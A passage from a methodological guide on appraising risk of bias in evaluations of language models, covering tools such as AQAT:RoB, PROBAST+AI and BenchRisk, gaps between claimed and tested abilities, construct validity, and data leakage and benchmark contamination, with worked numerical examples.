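Moving the reporting domain to the additional considerations also moved Ye's advice on missing answers there, even though missing answers can distort a score. Suppose a chatbot fails to respond to 40 of 200 questions, and the researchers grade only the other 160. If 128 of those answers are correct, they will report 80%, but the chatbot answered only 64% of all the questions correctly. None of the nine subdomains clearly covers missing answers, whereas Cochrane's current tool for trials has a full domain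 for missing outcome data. Reviewers who use AQAT:RoB would do well to add a rated question about missing answers.

### The three forms compared

The table compares both forms with the part of PROBAST+AI that covers testing a model. "Adapted PROBAST" is the form from Kell's review, as the article describes it.

| | Adapted PROBAST (2024) | AQAT:RoB (2026) | PROBAST+AI, evaluation part (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
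| Intended for | Papers on medical question-answering systems | Studies in which people grade a language model's answers to medical questions | Tests of models that predict a health outcome |
| Test cases | Are the questions realistic, and do they cover the stated task? | Where did the questions come from, how did researchers choose them, and did they change them? | Are the data sources and study design appropriate, and the participants representative? |
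| Inputs | Did developers choose features without looking at the answers? | What was the exact wording of the prompts? | Did researchers measure predictors consistently and without knowing the outcome, and would doctors have them in time? |
| Answer key | Where did the answers come from? | Who wrote the reference answers, and how did researchers choose among them? | Did researchers define and assess the outcome properly, and without knowing the predictors? |
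| Choice among several outputs | No separate domain | How many answers did the model generate, and which ones did people grade? | No question |
| Graders | No separate domain | Were they suitable, and did they know the source of each answer? | No question |
| Analysis | No domain named in the article | Did the metrics fit the aim, and did researchers fix the outcomes in advance? | Seven questions, including sample size, missing data, leakage and resampling |
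| Applicability | Rated for questions, features and answers | No separate rating | Rated for participants, predictors and outcome |
| Main omissions | Grading and statistical analysis | Missing answers, statistical analysis and scoring by computer | Grading of free text |

AQAT:RoB and PROBAST+AI complement each other. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its own records and asks doctors to grade the model's answers about new patients. AQAT:RoB covers the doctors and the choice of answers. The appraiser could add two questions from PROBAST+AI, on whether the researchers avoided data leakage and whether they handled missing data appropriately. AQAT:RoB addresses leakage only in its guidance on where questions come from, which recommends that authors state whether the model's training data included the test questions.

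AQAT:RoB also lacks a separate rating for applicability. It treats a mismatch between the test questions and the intended use as a source of bias, much as Kell's team did. A reviewer whose question differs from the study's has nowhere to record the difference, and should add an applicability rating from PROBAST+AI.

### Whether AQAT:RoB was the first

Ye calls AQAT:RoB the first risk-of-bias tool designed specifically for studies in which people grade language models' answers. The adapted PROBAST is another obvious candidate for the first such tool, because it appeared two years earlier, it covered question answering in medicine, and Kell and colleagues suggested that other researchers might find it useful.

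Ye's team probably missed Kell's review because of their search terms. They searched PubMed for papers mentioning "risk of bias" or "quality assessment" together with "large language models", "generative AI" or "chatbot". The review's abstract mentions risk of bias but none of the last three terms. The team also searched a library of appraisal tools, where a form in the supplement to a review would be easy to overlook.

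The claim still holds if read narrowly. Most of the systems in Kell's review were not chatbots, and only seven of the 79 studies reported evaluations by users. Kell's team also made their form for one review, and their article describes no Delphi process. But AQAT:RoB was not the first attempt to appraise question-answering studies by their questions and answers. Ye's article compares it with four older tools, none of which covers questions, but the comparison omits the adapted PROBAST, which does.

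### What carries over outside medicine

None of AQAT:RoB's domains depends on medicine, although its developers had medical studies in mind and Ye expects that it would need adaptation and validation in other fields. Take the test of software repair from the end of the last section, in which a system has to fix faulty programs:

- For the questions, the appraiser would look at where the faulty programs came from, whether the researchers left out difficult ones and whether they rewrote the descriptions of the faults.
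- The checks that a repaired program must pass take the place of the reference answers. They may be too lenient and accept a bad repair, or too strict and reject a good one.
- The system may have had several attempts at each fault. If the researchers counted only the best attempt, the score is too high as an estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds.
- No people grade the repairs, so blinding does not apply. The appraiser would have to examine the scoring software instead.
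- The outcome should match the claim. Passing the checks is weak evidence that a repair is easy for other programmers to maintain.

The evaluators domain needs the most rewriting because many evaluations outside medicine use a program or another language model as the grader. Some tests also lack an answer key. For example, if readers rate how persuasive a chatbot's essays are, the appraiser can mark the reference answers as not applicable but should then look harder at who the readers were and what they knew.

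A reviewer who adapts a form this way should pilot it on a few papers before the review starts. Ye's pilot involved medical studies and physicians, so it cannot show whether software engineers would interpret the same prompts consistently.

### Rating a benchmark instead of a study

Many researchers who evaluate AI run a system on a benchmark, a published set of tasks with a scoring method, instead of writing their own questions. Hundreds of other papers may have used the same benchmark. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed BenchRisk, a way to rate the benchmarks themselves. They worked through the documentation of 26 benchmarks for language models and listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real-world decision. They also listed 196 mitigations, or steps that make a failure less likely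 or less serious.

BenchRisk gives each benchmark a score in five dimensions:

- comprehensiveness: whether the tasks cover the use that the benchmark is supposed to represent;
- intelligibility: whether users can understand what the scores mean;
- consistency: whether the scores are stable enough to rely on;
- correctness: whether the scores are free of systematic error;
- longevity: whether the benchmark will stay reliable as developers learn about it and train on it.

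BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and sets its likelihood at 1 until the benchmark's developers act to reduce it. Risk is severity times likelihood. One failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that system developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune a system to it. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, and the BenchRisk team estimated that this reduces the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure mode. BenchRisk then adds up the points in each dimension and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100.

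AILuminate had the highest average, 74, though one of its authors also worked on BenchRisk. Most of the others scored poorly on longevity. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 70 for correctness but 5 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low longevity scores to academic researchers publishing their test data so that others can replicate the results. BetterBench, an earlier rating scheme, gives credit for making the data accessible. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BenchRisk and BetterBench scores.

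BenchRisk depends heavily on judgement. Its developers estimated the severities and the effects of the mitigations themselves. When five of them separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. The developers gave credit only for steps they could confirm from public information, so a poorly documented benchmark scores low where PROBAST's rating would be "unclear". They plan to accept statements from benchmark developers without asking for evidence in future.

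The main difficulty for reviewers is that BenchRisk scores a benchmark, while they need to judge the risk of bias in a particular study's result. Suppose two papers report scores on GPQA. The first tests a model whose training ended before the questions were published, and gives it one attempt at each. The second tests a newer model with ten different prompts and reports only the best score. GPQA's BenchRisk score is the same in both cases, but the second result is much more likely to be too high.

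Some of the five dimensions do not concern bias either. Comprehensiveness is closer to applicability, and consistency partly reflects random error. Low intelligibility may lead readers to misunderstand an accurate score. An average of all five therefore cannot replace a risk-of-bias rating, and it has the same weakness as the older point scales for clinical trials.

The list of failure modes is more useful to a reviewer than the scores. If 20 papers in a review use the same benchmark, the reviewer can examine its questions and answer key once and copy the findings into all 20 assessments. The reviewer still needs to check the prompts, the number of attempts and the model's possible exposure to the questions separately for each paper. Some failure modes also suggest what to check. For example, McGregor and colleagues warn that using a language model to write the test questions may favour or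 penalise particular systems. A reviewer who finds this in a benchmark's documentation can look up which model was used and whether any of the 20 papers tested that model or a closely related one.

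## Judging the gap between the stated problem and what was tested

Kell and colleagues defined risk of bias as the risk that what researchers do diverges from the problem they say they are solving, for example because their dataset is unrealistic. Comparing the stated problem with what was tested is a sensible first step in any appraisal because it establishes what the reported score is meant to estimate. If a chatbot scores 88%, an appraiser cannot judge whether that is too high without knowing which questions the score is meant to cover.

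Overlap between training and test data can inflate a score even when every test question is realistic, so an appraiser should check for it separately.

### Four steps for finding the gap

1. Write the authors' claim in one sentence. The abstract or conclusion usually has it. If the abstract is broader than the methods section, use the broader version, because most readers will remember that one.
2. List what the claim implies about the tasks, the users and the conditions. Tasks include the topics, the difficulty and the phrasing. Users are the people who ask the questions and act on the answers. Conditions include the information and tools available to the system.
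3. Compare each item on the list with the data that the researchers used.
4. Decide whether each difference would shift the score, and in which direction.

A different mix of questions changes a system's score only if the system is more accurate on some kinds than on others. Suppose a system answers 90% of simple questions and 60% of compound ones correctly. If 80% of the test questions are simple, it will score 84%. On the questions that doctors ask, if only 30% are simple, it would score 69%. The test would then overstate the system's accuracy by 15 percentage points, which is the difference in the share of simple questions (50 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy (0.3). An appraiser can do this calculation whenever a paper gives accuracy by type of question and there is some evidence about the real mix.

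A gap between the stated problem and the test can make a score too high or too low. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes both. Questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on them may overestimate how well a model handles similar problems with larger numbers. The review also found that 21.1% of its benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format will score too low.

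Sometimes an appraiser can tell that a gap matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score. The appraiser should still give a rating of high, not unclear, and record that the direction is unknown.

Reading enough questions for the third step can take a long time if a benchmark has thousands. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that takes a description of an intended use and retrieves matching questions from many benchmarks. A reviewer interested in drug interactions could use it to see how many questions concern them and how they are worded. If the tool finds few, either the benchmarks cover the topic poorly or the search missed some questions, so the reviewer should also try other search terms. The reviewer needs another source to find out how often doctors ask about drug interactions.

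### Doctors' questions tested on exam questions

Suppose researchers claim that their system "answers the questions doctors ask during consultations". They tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam, and it scored 88%.

| | What the claim implies | What the researchers used | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Short questions that may leave out important facts | Full case descriptions with all the facts needed | Too high |
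| Topics | The problems that come up in a working day | A syllabus that gives rare diseases plenty of space | Could go either way |
| Form of answer | Free text | A choice of five options | Too high |
| Users | Doctors who phrase questions in their own way and ask follow-up questions | No users | Too high if doctors leave out facts or misread answers |
| Conditions | Current local guidelines apply | One fixed answer, whatever the hospital | Too high if local practice differs |

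The effect of the answer options is easy to estimate. A system that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will score 68%, because one guess in five is right. The effect of the topics is less certain. A system might do better on many everyday questions, such as the usual dose of a common antibiotic, because they are easier than anything in the exam.

Published comparisons suggest that exam scores are usually too high to serve as estimates of performance in clinical practice. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, of which 21 mainly tested knowledge, 15 tested tasks closer to practice and three did both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but 45% to 69% on the practice-based benchmarks.

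These ranges are weak evidence about the size of the gap. They come from separate studies with different tasks and scoring methods, and Gong and colleagues did not pool them. HealthBench, one of the practice-based benchmarks, gives the model a conversation and grades its reply to the last message against criteria written by physicians, so a 60% score is not equivalent to 60% on a multiple-choice exam. The review's search also ended in August 2025, and newer models may score higher on both kinds of test. The review cites another study that made a closer comparison by testing models on medical cases in two forms. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% when the model received a traditional written case and 62.7% when it had to converse with the patient.

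An appraiser would therefore rate the imaginary paper at high risk of bias and note that 88% is probably too high. The rating would be less justified if the appraiser pointed out only that the questions came from an exam and gave no reason to expect a different score on doctors' questions.

The users matter more if a paper claims that its system helps doctors make better decisions. Testing a system by itself cannot support a claim about the people who use it, however realistic the questions are. Gong and colleagues cite randomised evidence that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians.

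### How many medical studies use patient data

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help find and classify 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real-world patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

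Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with patient data were prospective randomised trials. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 5% of studies used data from real patient care. The share may have grown since then, but the two reviews found and classified studies differently, so the figures do not establish a trend.

The other 77% of studies are not all at high risk of bias. If a team tests a model on exam questions and claims only that the model can pass the exam, there is no gap between the claim and the test. Patient data doesn't guarantee a good match either. If researchers use records from a specialist cancer hospital to support a claim about general practice, they have tested the model on the wrong patients.

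### Where bias ends and applicability begins

In the four steps, a reviewer compares the data with the paper's claim. The reviewer must also compare the data with the review's own question and record the result under applicability. For a review of how well systems answer doctors' questions, the two comparisons can give the following results.

| Authors' claim | Test questions | Risk of bias from the gap | Concern about applicability |
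|---|---|---|---|
| Answers doctors' questions | Collected from doctors at work | Low | Low |
| Passes the licensing exam | From the exam | Low | High |
| Answers doctors' questions | From the exam | High | High |

PROBAST+AI separates risk of bias from applicability in much the same way. Its question about whether the dataset is representative counts towards the rating for quality or risk of bias, not applicability. Moons and colleagues give the example of a model whose data suited its developers' purpose but not the reviewer's. The reviewer would rate concern about the quality of its development as low and concern about applicability as high.

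In QUADAS-3, the authors' claim matters less because reviewers compare each study with the ideal trial for the review's own question. When a study departs from that trial, the reviewer has to decide whether the departure makes the estimate wrong or makes it a correct estimate of something else. For example, an exam score is wrong if researchers drop every question that the system failed to answer. If they keep all the questions, the score may be correct, but it doesn't estimate how the system would do with doctors' questions.

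This approach is useful when authors exaggerate. Suppose a review is about exam performance, and one included paper has the mismatch in the last row of the table. The reviewer will record the 88% as an exam score, and it may be accurate as one. Rating it at high risk of bias because the abstract mentions consultations would be a mistake, but the reviewer can criticise the paper's conclusion in the text. An appraiser should therefore write down what each number will represent in the review before rating it.

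Kell and colleagues rated applicability against general clinical practice, which makes it hard to separate from risk of bias. Many of the papers described systems meant for medicine in general, so the same unrealistic questions could lead to a high rating for both risk of bias and applicability concerns.

Reviewers find it hard to distinguish risk of bias from concerns about applicability, even with established tools. In *Understanding the difference between risk of bias and concerns regarding applicability*, Holmes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) describe a project to find out how often reviewers confuse the two. They collected 50 Cochrane reviews that had used QUADAS-2 and had rated the applicability of the reference standard as a high concern in at least one study. The reviewers had departed from the tool's definition of applicability in seven of these reviews and had explained their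 concern too briefly in another 21.

### What a double penalty does to a review

Suppose a review of how well systems answer doctors' questions includes 20 papers, all with that as their stated problem. Twelve use exam questions but are otherwise sound. Three use realistic questions, but some of these leaked into the training data. The other five have no serious faults.

If the reviewers count unrealistic questions as bias, they will report that 15 of the 20 papers (75%) are at high risk. Readers may then conclude that all 15 scores are wrong in the same way, although the 12 exam scores are probably accurate for exams and the three scores inflated by leaked questions are not accurate for anything. If the reviewers also rate the 12 papers as a high concern for applicability and lower their confidence in the evidence once for each rating, they will penalise those papers twice for one fault.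 They would penalise the three papers with leaked questions only once, even though those scores are arguably less useful.

Reviewers should give both ratings rather than leave one blank, because both definitions apply and some readers will look at only one column. They should write the same reason next to each rating and lower confidence in the result only once. They should also report how many papers are at high risk solely because of the gap. In this example, readers would then learn that 12 papers tested the wrong questions and 3 measured performance incorrectly.

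### When a test is named after an ability

Many authors use a benchmark score as evidence that a system has an ability, such as reasoning, rather than that it can do a particular task. Whether the benchmark captures that ability is a matter of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as intelligence directly, so they infer them from tests.

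Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles published up to 2024 from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers then recorded how each team had defined the ability being tested, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

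- Definitions: 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.
- Realism: fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- Choice of questions: 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
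- Reuse: 38.2% took at least some material from human exams or other existing sources.
- Evidence: 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. This was a low bar, since it could be a suggestion by the authors that their design better captured what users want.

These percentages are approximate. A single reviewer did the main assessment of most papers. When two people assessed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

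GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how the verdict depends on the claim. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of how well a model solves such problems. Its developers also presented it as a test of informal reasoning, and said the problems require both reading comprehension and logic. A model could therefore fail because it misread a problem, and its score alone would not show this. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such additional skills separately and analysing the errors. An appraiser can do a rough version of this error analysis by reading 20 or 30 wrong answers, if they are published, and counting how many involve the ability in question.

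### Checking the name against the scores

Bean's team judged benchmarks from the papers that introduced them, but researchers can also test construct validity with data. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that if two teams independently build good tests of the same ability, the scores on both should correlate strongly. It also argues that correlations are not enough without a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities and to the chosen tasks.

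In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each was meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with the answer format.

Benchmarks for the same safety property often disagreed. Many correlations between benchmarks for the same property were close to zero or negative for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning. A shared format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a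 shared subject did.

The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A reviewer who collected those figures as evidence about bias might mostly be comparing how well the models reason.

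The study is a limited guide to individual benchmarks. Better models tend to do better at everything, which could explain why reasoning and knowledge scores rise together even if the abilities are distinct. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for this. Safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several different things, each of which some benchmark measures well. The study also included only single-turn tasks, so the pattern may differ for systems that work through many steps.

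When a paper claims a broad ability such as "reasoning", it maklittle sense to ask whether a score of 82% is too high, because nobody has defined a full set of reasoning tasks on which the model has a true score. The practical solution is to rewrite the claim as the narrowest one that the test supports, such as "solves 82% of school mathematics problems of this kind", and rate the risk of bias against that. The appraiser can then record separately how much evidence the paper gives for the broader claim. If a review is about reasoning in general, weak evidence for the broader claim also raises concern about applicability.

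## Checking data splits, leakage and contamination

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the system during development. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions leaked into the training data. The system answers 95% of the leaked questions and 70% of the others correctly. That is 190 + 560 = 750 correct answers, so the paper reports 75%. On fresh questions the system would score about 70%, so the reported figure is about five points too high.

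The excess is the leaked share (0.2) multiplied by the difference in accuracy (25 points), which is five points. This assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest. If the system would have answered 80% of them correctly without any leak, its true score on the whole test would be 72%, and leakage added three points. An appraiser can also set an upper limit without knowing either accuracy. If 2% of the questions leaked, for example, the score is at most two points too high.

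Few papers give such numbers, so the appraiser has to work from the methods section. These checks follow the order in which researchers usually carry out a study:

1. Did the researchers hold back any data for testing?
2. What unit did they split: patients, documents, authors, sites or dates?
3. Did they keep preprocessing, feature selection and tuning inside the training part?
4. Did they use the test set more than once?
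5. Could a pretrained model have seen the test data before the study began?

PROBAST+AI deals with the first three checks in evaluation questions 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. None of its questions mentions pretraining.

### Held-out data

Question 4.1 is "Was model evaluation based on only apparent performance avoided?" The answer is "no" if the researchers scored the model only on its training data. For example, a decision tree that grows a separate branch for each of 500 training patients will classify all 500 correctly, even if the data are random noise.

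Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model without training anything. A team that rewrites its prompt twenty times while checking the score on 200 questions, and then reports the final score on those same questions, has used them as development data. The appraiser should answer "no" unless the team also tested the finished prompt on new questions.

### The unit of the split

Question 4.5 applies if researchers divided their data into training and test sets. An appraiser can answer "yes" only if there was "evidence that data leakage was avoided", so a paper with no description of how the data were split does not qualify.

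A common mistake is to split data by image or record when the claim is about people. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue samples and had observations of the same patients in both the training and test sets. The claim concerned new patients, but a model could score well by recognising patients from the training set. If a team has ten images from each of 100 patients and randomly puts a fifth of the images in the test set, almost every test image will come from a patient who also has images in the training set. For any given test image, the chance that the patient's other nine images are all in the test set too is about one in two million.

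The right unit depends on the claim.

| The claim is about | Researchers should keep together | What a system could otherwise exploit |
|---|---|---|
| New patients | All records of one patient | Features peculiar to that patient |
| New documents | All questions written from one document | Facts it learned from the other questions |
| New writers | All posts by one author | The author's style and favourite topics |
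| New hospitals | All data from one site | Traces of the site's scanners and routines |
| Future cases | All cases after a cut-off date | Knowledge of later events |

Kapoor and Narayanan allow related cases in the training and test sets when the claim is about cases that are related in the same way. For example, an app that warns a regular user of tomorrow's migraine may learn from that user's past attacks, but the test days should come after the training days.

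Splitting by patient or document also fails to prevent leakage if the same case appears twice under different names, as can happen when researchers merge several public datasets. The appraiser should look for a statement that the researchers removed duplicates before the split.

### Preparation, feature selection and tuning

Researchers can leak information by preparing the data before they split it, even if they split it correctly. Suppose a team copies each of 20 sick patients ten times to balance its dataset, and then splits the data at random. Copies of the same patient will end up in both the training and test sets. Filling in missing values causes a subtler leak if the team estimates them from all the data, because the training set then contains information from the test cases.

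Choosing the model's inputs using the full dataset can do more damage. Suppose a team has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 laboratory measurements that are all random noise. The team picks the 20 measurements that best separate the ill from the healthy in all 100 patients, then cross-validates a model that uses them. The cross-validated accuracy could easily exceed 80%, although accuracy in new patients would be 50%, because the team had already used every patient's diagnosis to choose the measurements.

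Question 4.6 is meant to catch this. If researchers used resampling, such as cross-validation, the appraiser checks whether they repeated "all model development steps" each time. In the example, the team should have chosen 20 measurements separately in each round, using only that round's training patients. If researchers made a single split instead, the appraiser counts the same fault under question 4.5.

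Some inputs reveal the answer however carefully researchers split the data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In PROBAST+AI, the appraiser should record this problem in the predictors domain, under the question about whether each input would be available when someone used the model. The appraiser should not count it again as a splitting fault.

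### Repeated use of the test set

A test set gradually becomes development data if researchers change the system after seeing its scores. Suppose a team tries 50 versions on the same 500 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will score about 75% by luck. With 5,000 questions, it would score about 71.5%. Real versions tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

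Authors rarely say that they chose a model version by its test score. One sign is a table of test scores for dozens of settings when the abstract quotes only the highest. Another is a score from the "best epoch" (the point in training at which the model did best) with no mention of separate tuning data. If the authors report that they chose a main version in advance, the appraiser can use that version's score instead.

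In some contests, an independent organiser keeps the test data secret until the end, which removes the temptation to use it while building a model. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with ordinary research, in which the people building the model have access to the whole dataset.

### Why a random split divides the two fields

Machine-learning researchers routinely test on a random tenth or fifth of their data, which clinical methodologists often consider a weakness. Andaur Navarro and colleagues observe that researchers often relied on a random split, although cross-validation and bootstrapping are generally considered more appropriate. In bootstrapping, researchers rebuild the model on many random resamples of their patients and measure how much better each version does on its own resample than on the original data. They then subtract the average difference from the original model's score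 on the data used to build it.

Much of the disagreement stems from the size of the dataset. A team with 300 patients that holds back 60 loses a fifth of its training data, and if the true accuracy is 80%, the test score could easily be ten points too high or too low. If the team tried ten random splits and reported the best, the score would typically be about seven points above the average of the ten. A team with 50,000 images can hold back 10,000 with little loss and measure accuracy to within a point. Retraining a large neural network hundreds of times would also take a lot of computing, and a fixed public split lets other teams compare their results.

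A single random split that the team chose without looking at the results makes a small study imprecise but not biased, so it does not justify a high risk-of-bias rating by itself. That rating is easier to defend if the team tried several splits or put related cases on both sides of the split.

A large dataset can also count in a study's favour. According to Moons and colleagues, reviewers who rated the analysis domain at high risk of bias because a model had no external validation may still rate the overall risk as low. They can do this only if the developers used a large dataset and some form of internal validation, and the other three domains are at low risk.

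### How often reviewers have found these faults

Two large reviews of medical models used the original PROBAST to assess such faults. Andaur Navarro and colleagues searched PubMed for studies published in 2018 and 2019, screened a random tenth of nearly 25,000 records and had two people assess each of the 152 included studies. They judged that overfitting was not properly handled in 59 of the 152 developed models (39%) and could not tell for another 17.

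A companion review, published in 2022 by an overlapping team, covered machine-learning models for cancer prognosis. It included 62 publications from January to early September 2019, which described 152 developed models, coincidentally the same number as in the other review. The reviewers rated 84% of these models at high risk of bias. Of 37 external validations, they rated 51% high, 46% unclear and one low. They listed split-sample validation among the main reasons for high ratings, whereas Andaur Navarro's team counted it as a way of examining overfitting, so the similar totals rest on partly different standards. Both samples also predate today's language models.

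In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) used PROBAST to assess 47 studies, most of which tried to detect depression from people's posts. About 17% of the studies did not divide their data adequately into training, validation and test sets. Only 27.7% tuned their models properly, though poor tuning does not always involve the test set.

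Kapoor and Narayanan did the widest survey of leakage. Their 2022 preprint collected 20 papers that had reported errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 studies. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), reports 294 affected studies. By May 2024, the running list on their web page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The table shows how many of the 41 papers reported each type of leakage; some reported several.

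| Type of leakage | Example | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on its training data | 14 |
| Related cases in both sets | Images of one patient on both sides | 11 |
| Preprocessing before the split | Missing values estimated from all the data | 10 |
| Feature selection before the split | Inputs chosen with the help of test cases | 9 |
| Inputs that give away the answer | Blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure | 7 |
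| Unrepresentative test set | Borderline cases of autism left out | 6 |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets | 4 |
| Training on the future | Test data older than the training data | 4 |

An unrepresentative test set does not necessarily mean that the model has seen anything it should not have, so an appraiser would often record it as a gap between the claim and the test. The totals cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that had found errors. A single review of legal research, which found faults in 156 of 171 studies, accounts for nearly a quarter of the 648 papers. But most of the reviews examined only the papers' text, not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

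Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field, the prediction of civil wars, in more detail. They found 12 papers that used a separate test set and shared complete code and data. Four had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

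No one could have found these errors by reading the papers, so a "yes" to question 4.5 is only as reliable as the authors' description. If the code is public, an appraiser can find the line that splits the data and read everything before it. If it isn't, the appraiser can write to the authors. Kapoor and Narayanan propose an information sheet where researchers explain why their test set stayed separate, why each input is legitimate and why the test cases suit the claim. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

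### Why the authors' own split no longer protects them

Contamination is leakage in which test questions or their answers were in a language model's training text. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 exam questions from a public website, trains an existing language model further on 800 and tests it on the other 200. The hospital has kept its training and test questions separate, but the model's developer may have collected the whole website as training text years earlier, including the 200 test questions and their answers.

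Keeping a benchmark off one website is not enough to prevent contamination, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026). Even benchmarks with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's outputs.

Contaminated training text may contain a test question without its answer, the question with its answer, or a discussion of a very similar problem. An appraiser should note which is likely, because a question without its answer will usually help a model less than the other two.

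### How much exposure raises a score

Knowing that a model has seen a benchmark does not establish how far its score is off. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by deliberately exposing models. The experiment used 2,048 new sets of small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model without that fact could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model for each programming language and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had scores from one version that had received its fact and one that had not.

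Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%. The average gain was 6.3 points for both the original wording and paraphrases. When Singh also changed the structure of the tasks, for example by renaming parts of a database, the average gain was still 4.1 points.

Reviewers should not subtract these figures from published scores. Singh's models could not work out the answers by reasoning, whereas a model that already solves 90% of a real benchmark can gain at most ten points from leaked questions. The training data also contained each fact 64 times, as 32 copies in each of two formats, but the number of copies of a real question varies widely. The gains apply to exposed questions, so if a fifth of a benchmark had leaked, the total score would rise by a fifth as much.

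### Evidence to look for

Dates are usually the quickest thing to check. The appraiser needs to know when the questions and answers became public and when the developer stopped collecting training text (the training cutoff). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording the interval between these dates in any contamination audit.

| Evidence | Why it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are newer than the training cutoff | The developer could not have collected them | The authors adapted older questions, or the system can search the web during the test |
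| The test set is private | The answers are not on public websites | Earlier tests sent the questions to a company that kept them |
| The authors rewrote public questions | The model cannot rely on the exact wording | It may still benefit from having seen the original |
| Someone searched the training text for the questions | This is direct evidence about exposure | A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations |

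Rewriting test questions protects against contamination less than it seems to, as Singh's experiment indicates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. Paraphrasing a public benchmark is not enough by itself to justify rating a paper at low risk of bias.

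Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff can help detect contamination. If it scores 85% on the earlier questions and 70% on the later ones, contamination and harder new questions are both plausible explanations. The case for contamination is stronger if an older model, whose cutoff came before both sets, does equally well on both.

### How well detectors work

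When the training text is secret, researchers try to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Many detectors depend on how confidently the model predicts the wording of a test question. Reviewers have little reason to rely on these detectors, based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detectors on 25 models, in cases where they knew whether developers had trained the model on the data. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The detectors failed for different reasons:

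- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. It can raise a false alarm if the two sets differ in topic or style.
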